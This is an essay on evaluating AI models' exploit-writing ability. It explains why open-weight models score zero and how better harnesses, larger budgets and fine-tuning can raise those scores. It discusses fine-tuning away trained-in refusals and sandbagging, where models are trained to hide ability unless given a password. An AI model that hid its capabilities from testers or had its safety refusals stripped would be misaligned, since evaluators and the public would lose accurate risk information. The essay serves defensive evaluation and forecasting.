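*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the same models in the same month, and an open-weight model scored above zero. It gave each model an input that already triggered the bug, so the model could start from a crash. It also switched off the standard defences, including the V8 sandbox. Its 898 tasks cover 520 bugs in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each model had one two-hour attempt per task.

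Wang and colleagues then switched the defences back on and reran the tasks that each model had solved.

| Model | Solved with defences off | Still solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 4 | 0 |

GLM-5.1, the only open-weight model in the test, succeeded four times, all in ordinary programs. On the V8 bugs it scored zero, even with the sandbox off and a working crash to start from. That fits ExploitBench, where GLM usually got stuck well before the sandbox could stop it. With defences on, GLM-5.1 lost all four successes and three closed models (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Gemini) lost all of theirs, so a tester who had used only that setting would have reported a zero for all four models.

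Wang and colleagues also used more tasks than ExploitBench, which made a score of zero less likely. If they had picked only 41 of their tasks at random, the number in ExploitBench, GLM-5.1 would have scored zero 83% of the time. Opus 4.6, with almost four times as many successes, would have scored zero about half the time.

GLM-5.1's score of four out of 898 also slightly understates its ability, because many of the bugs have no working exploit. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the benchmark's creators estimate that only 60–70% can lead to code execution, even with defences off. If 65% can, GLM solved about 0.7% of the possible tasks and Mythos Preview about 27%. GLM also refused 23 tasks on safety grounds and broke into seven further targets through unintended bugs.

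GLM-5.1 might have done better with more time. It used an average of 118 of the 120 minutes allowed, and most of its failures came from running out of time. Opus 4.7 averaged 14 minutes, often ending its attempt early with the conclusion that the bug couldn't be exploited. Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview six hours per task. Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well beyond two hours. GLM-5.1 wasn't given the extra time, so it's hard to know which of the two it would have resembled.

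### How some closed models' zeros ended

Closed models have also scored zero on tests of complete attacks, and because developers release new ones so often, there is a record of how later models scored. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, describes a private set of simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model has to find a way into a network, move between machines and recover from its own mistakes. Irregular also gives models short exercises that each test one skill.

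OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* introduced GPT-5.2-Codex on 18 December 2025. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, the model averaged 80% on short exercises in finding and exploiting bugs, 79% on network attacks and 49% on avoiding detection, but it completed none of the full scenarios. Irregular attributed this to trouble with sequencing and adapting techniques, not with the techniques themselves.

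GPT-5.3-Codex followed on 5 February, the date of OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, it scored 72%, 86% and 53% on the same three skills and again completed no scenarios. Irregular judged it "materially similar" to the models before it.

Four weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) announced GPT-5.4, which solved 5 of the 11 scenarios. GPT-5.5 solved 7 in April. OpenAI reports average success rates of 9% for GPT-5.4 and 26% for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.4 solved nearly half the scenarios at least once but failed over 90% of its attempts.

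This was hard to predict from the partial scores. Between the two zeros, the average for exploiting bugs fell and the other two averages rose a little. On OpenAI's own set of 15 simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 and GPT-5.4 passed 11, which would have misled a forecaster. Some of the suddenness may come from changes in testing, since Irregular used its own harness for GPT-5.2-Codex and OpenAI's for GPT-5.3-Codex. After the earlier zero, Irregular had also warned that a different harness might be needed to show the model's best performance.

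Progress then slowed abruptly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved 7 scenarios, the same number as GPT-5.5, with an average of 28%. The trend across GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had suggested that it would solve nearly all the scenarios.

Epoch AI also lists 0% on the same test for models from two other closed developers, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model managed the early exploration of a network and sometimes got into a machine, but couldn't string the steps together. *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, also from Irregular, reports that the next version solved one scenario and that chaining steps was still its main weakness. So the first success after a zero can be five solved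 scenarios or just one.

A model can also score above zero on one test of complete attacks and still score zero on another. GPT-5.5 finished AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, while GPT-5.4 never finished it. On AISI's simulated industrial control system, Mythos Preview succeeded in three attempts out of ten, and every other model, including GPT-5.5, failed every attempt, according to AISI results that Epoch AI cites.

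### What the lower tiers can predict

Unlike a zero, an engine-level primitive sets a lower limit on a model's ability. GLM 5.1's three primitives show that it could sometimes do something well beyond crashing a browser engine. If its successor produced fifteen, that would be real progress, even if it still produced no full exploits. But a forecaster would have trouble using that progress to date the first full exploit.

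A straight-line extrapolation from two other Anthropic models would have badly underestimated Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.6 built engine-level primitives on 10 bugs and Opus 4.7 on 12, and neither got past the sandbox in the standard runs. At two more bugs per model, it would take another eleven or twelve models to match Mythos Preview's 35. Extrapolating from the zeros above that tier would predict no full exploits, but Mythos Preview had 18. The comparison shows that one model can be far ahead at every upper tier even when the models below it barely differ from each other. It doesn't measure the speed of progress, because the models differ in size and aren't a regular series of generations.

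A line drawn through partial-credit scores can also be too optimistic. With coaching, GPT-5.5 built engine-level primitives on nine more bugs, but the number on which it got past the sandbox fell from two to one. Gemini 3.1 Pro built primitives on more bugs than any other public model in the standard runs but never got past the sandbox. Ranking the two models by engine-level primitives would have put them in the wrong order for ExploitGym, where GPT-5.5 solved ten times as many tasks as Gemini. ExploitGym ran each model in its own developer's software, which may account for some of the difference. Because rankings can change from one test to another, relying on a single test is risky. When NIST, the US standards agency, later had only ExploitBench results for the open-weight Kimi K3, it gave its estimate of the model's overall hacking ability a wider margin of error.

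The higher tiers probably demand different skills than the lower ones. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 search for new bugs in widely used software for days at a time. The model found many promising crashes but never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI attributed this to the model's poor judgement about which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into a controlled primitive. The open-weight models got stuck at that last step on ExploitBench, and more practice at causing crashes might not help them much with it.

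Lee and Brumley go further and argue that the public models had reached a limit in reasoning that a larger budget wouldn't fix. They have one good reason, which is that failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. Their own figures don't support their other reason, that each step up takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last. In the runs where Mythos Preview got that far, it took on average 63 turns to reach the faulty code, 139 to build an engine-level primitive and 206 to get past the sandbox. For a model that can do each step, the next one seems to take about seventy more turns. That makes a sudden rise in the score more plausible, because a model that learns the missing step would have enough turns left to use it.

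Specialists also have trouble with this kind of forecast. Lee and Brumley describe bugs on which Mythos Preview eventually reached a much higher tier than experienced exploit researchers had expected. In one case, the model carried out a plan that Lee and another expert had discussed and dismissed as too complex.

The most useful warning sign on ExploitBench is probably an open-weight model getting past the sandbox, even on one bug. Mythos Preview did so on 21 of the 35 bugs where it had an engine-level primitive, and it turned 18 of those 21 into full exploits. GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox on two bugs and later turned one of them into a full exploit. Few obstacles remain after that step, so defenders who wait for the first full exploit would lose time and may gain very little extra certainty.

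## How much of a zero comes from the way the model was tested

*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested two newer open-weight models on the 21 ExploitBench bugs that Mythos Preview had exploited. With the benchmark's original harness, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro both scored zero on full code execution, as the open-weight models of the spring had. Using the same weights with a modified harness, DeepSeek exploited two of the bugs and MiMo exploited five.

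Both setups allowed up to 2,000 turns. The original harness ends a run as soon as the model replies without using a tool, usually to announce that it has finished or can't get any further. More than nine in ten runs ended that way before reaching the limit. The new harness instead tells the model to keep going. If four of the model's last 20 replies are attempts to stop, the harness has it summarise its work and restart from the summary. It also tells the model to write in a summary that it has not yet found a way to do X, rather than that "X is impossible".

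When Kang and colleagues removed that last instruction, DeepSeek's average fell from 6.65 milestones per run to 6.14. Removing the restarts lowered it to 5.32. Without the instruction, 83% of DeepSeek's runs had at least one summary that described some step as impossible, and the model sometimes completed that step later in the same run.

MiMo succeeded on five of the 21 bugs, or 24%, well above the 13% upper limit that its earlier zero implied. The formula behind that limit is valid only for the setup that produced the failures.

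The result also weakens Lee and Brumley's argument that a larger budget wouldn't have helped the public models, since a run can end well short of the turn limit because the model stopped too soon. Still, when Kang and colleagues simply told DeepSeek to continue, its average gain fell from 1.57 milestones in turns 101–200 to 0.04 in turns 501–600. An evaluator can check for early stopping by recording why each run ended and restarting some of the runs that the model ended itself.

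### Tokens, time and attempts

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured how token budget affects models' hacking ability in a 2026 study of time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The study used 291 tasks and ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

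That increase probably overstates the effect of the extra tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, explains that Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed, so the model got a second try as well as a larger token budget. If a model had an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, retrying its failures would raise its success rate to 75% even with the same budget. Repeated runs of a task tend to have the same result, so the real effect of a retry would be smaller, but separating it from the effect of the extra tokens would require a rerun at 2 million tokens. The 10.5-hour figure also comes from extending a fitted curve past the data, since the longest task in the summary's list takes a human 6.8 hours.

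AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, provides better evidence. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. The average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, so cost does little to justify a small budget on any one task, though running many tasks many times does get expensive.

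Larger token budgets used to matter less. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), most models stopped improving far below their token limits. AISI dates the change to November 2025 for hacking tests, and found that newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did.

Running out of tokens doesn't prove that the budget was too small. In a joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit on 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but a much larger budget barely raised its score. More time can also raise a model's score without adding skill. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests code-breaking, gave the closed model Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two. Its successes in the first tier rose from 42 to 47 out of 49, and the paper attributes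 the gains to time for building and running attacks rather than to new code-breaking ability.

Evaluators usually plot success against budget to see whether the curve is still rising at the cap. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does this by applying lower budgets to finished runs. This method can't show what would happen above the original cap. DeepSeek V4 Pro seemed to gain almost nothing from a larger budget in that study because its runs had a low cap from the start. With a zero score, the success curve is flat everywhere, so evaluators have to plot intermediate milestones instead.

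A model can also score zero because it was given too few attempts. Mythos Preview's success rate on AISI's simulated industrial control system was three in ten. At that rate, a model would score zero 70% of the time with one attempt and 34% of the time with three. Extra attempts are most useful on the tasks where the model has already got furthest.

### How much the harness matters

Several studies have run the same model in different harnesses. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses electrical engineering tasks, *PolyWorkBench* (2026) uses long workflows in several languages, and *Harness-Bench* (2026) uses a broad mix of practical tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects older results, including some from the HAL leaderboard. The table gives all scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

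| Model | Worst harness | Best harness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 (open-weight) | 44 | 78 | *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 78.1 | 79.0 | *PolyWorkBench* |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 61.8 | 70.3 | *Harness-Bench* |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | 64.3 | 69.5 | *Harness-Bench* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 66.5 | 73.1 | *Harness-Bench* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | 34 | 68 | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* |
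| GPT-5 (closed) | 12 | 46 | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* |

The way a model is tested can have a huge or negligible effect on its score, and this applies to closed models as much as to open-weight ones. GLM-4.6 did badly when it had to write answers in a harness made for editing code. Among harnesses that suit the task, differences of five to ten points seem more typical. None of these tests involves writing exploits, and a change of harness that adds eight points in the middle of a scale might add one success or none near the bottom.

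An evaluator can detect a poor fit between a model and the test setup by trying a second harness and by reading the transcripts for malformed tool calls or attempts to run programs that aren't installed. Running a stronger model in the same environment also helps. Mythos Preview's exploits show that ExploitBench supplies enough tools to build them, at least for a model that can use those tools well.

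Some tests withhold tools on purpose. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to trigger known bugs in two browser engines and the Linux kernel. It banned fuzzing, which bombards a program with automatically generated inputs, because it was meant to test reasoning about code. The final Linux runs also had no internet access. GPT-5.5 triggered 106 of the 137 Linux bugs in those runs, compared with 122 in earlier runs with internet access, where it sometimes downloaded the patch that the test was withholding. The grading also changed between runs, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of internet access. The restrictions suit a test of reasoning, but an attacker can fuzz and search the web, so a zero under these rules would be weaker evidence of how a model would do in a real attack.

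### Closed models often get their makers' software

SEC-bench Pro ran OpenAI's models in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code, each company's own software. It ran the open-weight models in OpenCode, a general-purpose harness. GPT-5.5 solved 201 of the 344 tasks, while GLM-5 solved 13, Kimi K2.5 solved 8 and MiniMax M2.5 solved 2.

Differences between harnesses are usually too small to explain a gap like that. But the open-weight models also used their full 90 minutes on only 4.6% of tasks, compared with 23.3% for the closed models. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that some of those early stops were avoidable. A few extra successes would make a big difference to MiniMax's results, since it scored zero on both browser engines.

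The advantage of a developer's own software may be small. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly beat METR's generic harnesses. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat the generic harness in 50.7% of the samples for Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% for GPT-5. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, even though no user was present.

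One test suggests that an open-weight model may gain more than closed ones from running in its own developer's harness. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran models on AI research tasks in Claude Code and in their developers' harnesses. Moving from Claude Code to the developer's harness raised Kimi K2.7 Code's average over three runs by 0.055 and GPT-5.5's by 0.019. Best-of-three scores changed by at most 0.035 for any model, and the ranking stayed the same. The harness mostly made Kimi more consistent, which might not be enough to turn a zero into a success.

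The evidence on exploits is thinner. Lee and Brumley tested only GPT-5.5 in its developer's own software. It produced its one full exploit there, at an average of $10 per run instead of $51. AISI says its July comparison probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. The obvious remedy is to run every model in both a shared harness and the best one available for it, and report both scores.

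### Refusals, hosting and hidden ability

A refusal scores the same as a failed attempt unless the evaluator separates them. Lee and Brumley search their transcripts for standard refusals after each run, and AISI repeats refused tasks. Refusals seem to have had little effect on open-weight models' scores in the tests so far. GLM-5.1 refused 23 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and leaving those out would raise its success rate from 0.45% to 0.46%.

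Refusals can distort the scores of closed models much more than those of open-weight models. SEC-bench Pro used Claude Opus 4.6 because guardrails blocked newer Claude models on the cloud service it used. OpenAI sells approved defenders separate access to models for vulnerability research, as *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes. An evaluator without that access may measure a closed model's guardrails rather than its ability, which would make its lead over open-weight models look too small.

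Hosting is mainly a problem for open-weight models, since outside companies often run them. A host might compress the weights, reduce the amount of text the model can consider or mishandle its tool calls. AISI used outside hosts for its July tests. Lee and Brumley found that direct access through developers cost half as much as a routed alternative but did not change the scores. That is mildly reassuring, though other hosts could be worse. An evaluator can check for such problems by running the same few tasks on a private copy of the weights and on the host's version.

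A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) discusses experiments in which researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. If the imitation is perfect, testers without the password can expose it only by changing the model. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restores the hidden ability, and adding random noise to a model that is concealing something can raise its score. Anyone can try both on an open-weight model. The studies of exploit-writing show no sign of sandbagging, but when a model wrongly calls a bug unexploitable, the transcript looks much the same whether the model is mistaken or holding back.

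### Can a good harness close most of the gap?

Some security specialists think the harness matters more than the model, at least for finding bugs. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the developer of an open-source harness called IronCurtain reports using it to reproduce discoveries credited to frontier models. The harness also found new vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. GLM 5.1 can therefore find real bugs, but this doesn't show that it finds them as often as a stronger model would.

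Tests by security companies also suggest that the setup affects the score. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) tested models on a web flaw that lets one user reach another's data. The score combined how many flaws a model found with how many of its reports were correct. GLM 5.2 scored 39% with only a prompt, Claude Code scored 32%, and Semgrep's purpose-built pipeline scored between 53% and 61%. The pipeline led both by more than the difference between them, but Semgrep sells the pipeline. Hacktron's *Open weight models vs frontier models* compares models more cleanly, because it ran all eight in the same harness and counted the real vulnerabilities each one found. The best closed models still led, by what Hacktron calls a narrow gap.

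A good harness plausibly removes much of open-weight models' disadvantage in finding bugs. I would not assume the same for exploits, because that work is harder to split into small independent searches and one missing step can ruin the attempt.

### Better testing lifts closed models too

A harness that helps an open-weight model usually helps a closed one too. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports a test by the company Graphistry in which GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, level with some closed setups. Claude Opus in Graphistry's own harness solved 35. When AISI raised its token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million per task, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same older closed models.

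In Kang and colleagues' results, MiMo with the new harness reached 67.0% of the milestones on the 21 bugs, ahead of GPT-5.5's 58.6%. But MiMo had 2,000 turns and GPT-5.5 had only 300, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Mythos Preview had already reached 91.1% in 300 turns, which left it little room to improve. A better harness would therefore shrink its measured lead over MiMo even if it helped both models equally.

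A better harness can bring forward an open-weight model's first success without helping open-weight models catch up. Suppose a closed model writes its first exploit in April, and a forecaster expects an open-weight model to follow in October. If someone then builds a harness equivalent to three months of progress, the open-weight model succeeds in July. The same harness would have let a closed model succeed in January, so the underlying delay is still six months. But defenders who started preparing in April have three months instead of six.

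### Why a zero can expire after release

Outsiders can keep improving the setup for an open-weight model for as long as anyone uses it, whereas the developer of a closed model can cut them off. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes the related point that patient attackers can refine their methods, build up knowledge and learn from failed attempts. An evaluator with only a few weeks can't reproduce that.

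The improvements can also be cheap. Kang and colleagues' best harness cost an average of $2.82 per run with DeepSeek and $14.56 with MiMo, compared with $204 for Mythos Preview's original runs. At three runs for each of 21 bugs, the totals are about $180 for DeepSeek and $920 for MiMo. The DeepSeek version is dated 31 July, and by November an academic team had obtained exploits from it that the standard harness missed. The first open-weight success on a test may therefore come from a model that has already scored zero on it, in which case defenders would not have a new release as a warning.

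## How far further training can lift a released model

Unlike a better harness, further training changes a model's weights, so a model that scores zero as released may score higher once people train it further. How much higher depends on why the model failed and on who does the training.

People use "fine-tuning uplift" to mean three different things:

- Restoring willingness: the model could already do the task but refused, and training stops the refusals.
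- Bringing out a latent skill: the model picked up the skill during its initial training but doesn't use it reliably when asked.
- Teaching a new skill: the weights don't contain the skill, and training has to put it there.

A zero score caused by refusals offers almost no reassurance, because people with the weights can often undo trained-in refusals. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) argues that bringing out a latent skill may also take very little data or computing, so people with few resources could do it.

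Outsiders can't easily tell a latent skill from a missing one, because in both cases the score goes up after training. The same paper proposes measuring how much information the training adds. This is done by adding up how badly the model predicts each training example just before training on it, then subtracting how badly the finished model predicts the same examples. The difference, in bits, is how much information the weights absorbed. A latent skill would presumably take far fewer bits than a new one, but the paper works this through on toy models, which are far simpler than models that can write exploits.

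### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking before deciding whether to release it. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

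For biology, the team trained the model to search the web as it worked, using public and in-house question sets. The released model scored zero on one of the four biology tests because it refused to answer. After training, it beat the expert baseline of about 20% on that test. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built a training set for that weakness.

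The hacking experiment used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, practice puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The professional-level challenges were kept for the final test. The further-trained model did slightly better on those than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model, including the further-trained one, scored 0% unless it got hints.

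So one score rose above zero and the other didn't. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so training couldn't improve its score by removing refusals. Web search didn't help much either. The trained model made no attempt to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Training on a stronger model's successful attempts and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps each added at most four percentage points. The team estimated that an attacker relying on repeated attempts would need 367 per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

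The team compared the trained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four biology tests and lower on the other three, and o3 matched or beat it on every hacking test. The trained model was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, often by a small margin. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

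The zero on the simulated networks is weaker evidence than it looks. o3 also scored zero, so the test may have been too hard to show any progress that gpt-oss made. The training set contained no real, previously unknown vulnerabilities, and the harness was simple. Wallace and colleagues also didn't train the other open-weight models in the same way, so they acknowledge that they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models.

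Their account of why the model failed is probably more useful to a forecaster than the scores. Most failures had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, guessed at answers and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Training on a few hundred hacking puzzles didn't fix those habits, but a developer's large training programme on long tasks might.

### Same base model, twice the exploit score

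A year later, Z.ai ran something close to that experiment. It released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The newer model's card, *GLM-5.3*, says that both use the same base model, which is the model after its initial training on text, and that "every gain comes from post-training". The table gives some of Z.ai's own scores.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% |
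| ExploitBench, average share of milestones | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two hours per task | 29 of 869 | 105 of 869 |
| ExploitGym, six hours per task | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0, long command-line tasks | 4.6% | 28.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7% | 62.5% |

CyberGym tests whether a model can produce an input that triggers a known bug, as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains, so it measures an early step towards an exploit. GLM-5.2 was already good at this, and the new training removed about a third of its failures. The gains were much larger on tests of complete exploits and other long tasks.

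The ExploitBench figure rose from about four of 16 milestones per bug to nearly nine. Since the two lowest tiers are worth only 31% of the total, GLM-5.3 must have built primitives on many bugs. The model card doesn't give the number of full exploits.

ExploitGym results show how much the extra training could lower the chance of a zero score. On 41 ExploitGym tasks picked at random, GLM-5.2 would have scored zero about a quarter of the time, and GLM-5.3 less than 1% of the time.

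Z.ai reported these figures for its own model. It ran GLM-5.3 on the exploit tests in Claude Code, but the card doesn't describe the setup for GLM-5.2, so a change of harness might account for part of the gain. Extra time doesn't explain the gain, because GLM-5.2 solved fewer tasks in six hours than GLM-5.3 did in two. Anthropic's assessment put GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview, which also makes a large real improvement likely.

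### What the training consisted of

Z.ai applied the reinforcement learning it had used for GLM-5.2 to many more, and more varied, practice environments, each a simulated workspace with a task in it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes one in which the model, acting as a machine-learning engineer, had to find out why a training system had slowed down, speed it up and prove that the output hadn't got worse. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that some tasks resemble several days of a senior engineer's work and require computing clusters, internal documents and code libraries.

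Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could write, so it had AI agents build them. Baseten's *GLM 5.3*, a post by a company that sells access to the model, describes how they were checked. One agent confirms that a task can be solved, and another process writes an automatic grader without access to the reference solution. Z.ai uses the grader only if it rewards a correct solution and gives nothing for an untouched or unfinished task. Without these checks, a model can learn to fool the grader instead of doing the work.

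Long tasks cause a further problem because some attempts finish much sooner than others. A common training method, GRPO, compares a group of attempts at the same task, so the computers may sit idle until the slowest attempt ends. Updating the model without waiting tends to make training unstable. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the method Z.ai used for GLM-5.2. The method learns from one attempt per task and limits how much any update can change the model, and it ran stably for a thousand training steps. When an attempt outgrows the model's context window, Z.ai's system summarises the history and continues from the summary, so training can include longer tasks. Baseten also describes a step in which several specialised teacher models grade the new model's output word by word.

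Accounts differ on whether Z.ai meant to make GLM-5.3 better at hacking. Z.ai calls the ability "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than expected, and KrASIA reports that the company did not train GLM-5.3 as a dedicated cybersecurity model. But Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* offers the most plausible way to reconcile these accounts. It says that Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, and that the ability to exploit them then grew more than Z.ai had intended.

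If that's right, open-weight models may start scoring above zero on exploit tests even if their developers don't aim for it. The developers all want models that can finish long programming jobs, and writing an exploit takes much of the same persistence and debugging. Z.ai acknowledges that GLM-5.3 is still better at finding and confirming bugs than at the deeper stages of exploitation, so the carry-over has limits.

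It's hard to say which kind of uplift this was. The base model had certainly seen a lot of code. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an earlier model in the series, describes an initial run on 27 trillion tokens that prioritized code and reasoning, followed by a phase of long agent tasks. Some of the skills needed to write exploits could have been latent after that training. Z.ai has not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3, and the model card doesn't state the cost or computing power used, so outsiders can't work out how much the model had to learn from scratch.

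The timing matters more to a forecaster, because the two announcements came about two months apart with no new base model in between. DeepSeek similarly updated V4 Flash at the end of July, keeping the architecture and changing the post-training. A forecaster who expects a zero score to last until a developer trains a bigger model could be badly wrong.

### Using fine-tuning to predict an ability

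Fine-tuning can also be used for forecasting. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked whether they could use models that perform no better than chance on a task to predict when larger ones would begin to succeed. They found that fine-tuning on the task made the ability appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data made it appear in still weaker ones.

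They describe performance on a task with a flat line that bends upwards at some point:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss after its initial training, so a lower L means a better model. B is the score from guessing, A is how steeply performance rises after the bend, and E is the loss at which the bend occurs. The amount of fine-tuning data, D, moves the bend according to

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

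where k, α and C are constants to fit. The forecaster fine-tunes weak models on different amounts of data, finds the bend for each amount, and extends the curve back to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. That gives a prediction for models without any fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues tested this with OpenLLaMA, a set of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the curve to partly trained versions of the smallest model and checked it against the other two. On a broad knowledge test and a set of school mathematics problems, the method worked with models trained on about a quarter of the computing power at which the ability appeared. On two other language tests, it worked only with models trained on about half. If a developer's computing power quadrupled every year, the method would give a year's warning on the first two tests and six months' on the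 others.

They also tried the method on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of them. The method predicted that a version with about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion) would start to succeed, but the team had no model of that size to test this on.

The method would have missed what happened with GLM-5.3, because it measures a model's progress by the loss after initial training, which is the same for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 since they share a base model. Snell and colleagues doubt that their method will carry over to models trained in other ways, or that fine-tuning will do as much for agents that have to combine many skills. Writing exploits clearly requires combining many skills.

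A simpler version could still be useful. An evaluator could take an open-weight model that scores zero, fine-tune it on growing numbers of exploit examples and see whether the score rises. If a few hundred examples were enough to raise it, the original model was probably close to having the ability. In the 2024 tests, the smallest sets of examples that worked were often about that size. The evaluator would have to keep the resulting model private, as OpenAI did with its trained versions of gpt-oss.

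### Zeros that fine-tuning doesn't easily undo

A developer can try to keep a released model's score at zero by leaving dangerous material out of its initial training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed 8–9% of documents. The models trained on filtered data did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects but had little knowledge of biological threats.

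The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models' scores stayed low, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. This is good evidence that some zeros reflect missing knowledge, which an attacker can't restore with a quick round of training.

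However, each fine-tuning attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues admit that someone able to run 100 training steps could run thousands more for little extra money, and they think good data would be harder to get than computing time. They say the datasets and tests they relied on cost over $200,000 to build.

The filtered models could also use the missing information when it was in the prompt, and no safeguard in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with prompts like these. The tests were multiple-choice questions about facts, chosen as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so they don't show whether a filtered model could carry out a long task.

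Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Restoring its medical knowledge took 13 times as much fine-tuning data as undoing a leading method of erasing knowledge after training. The filter's effect grew with model size, but the fine-tuning needed to undo it shrank as a share of the original training.

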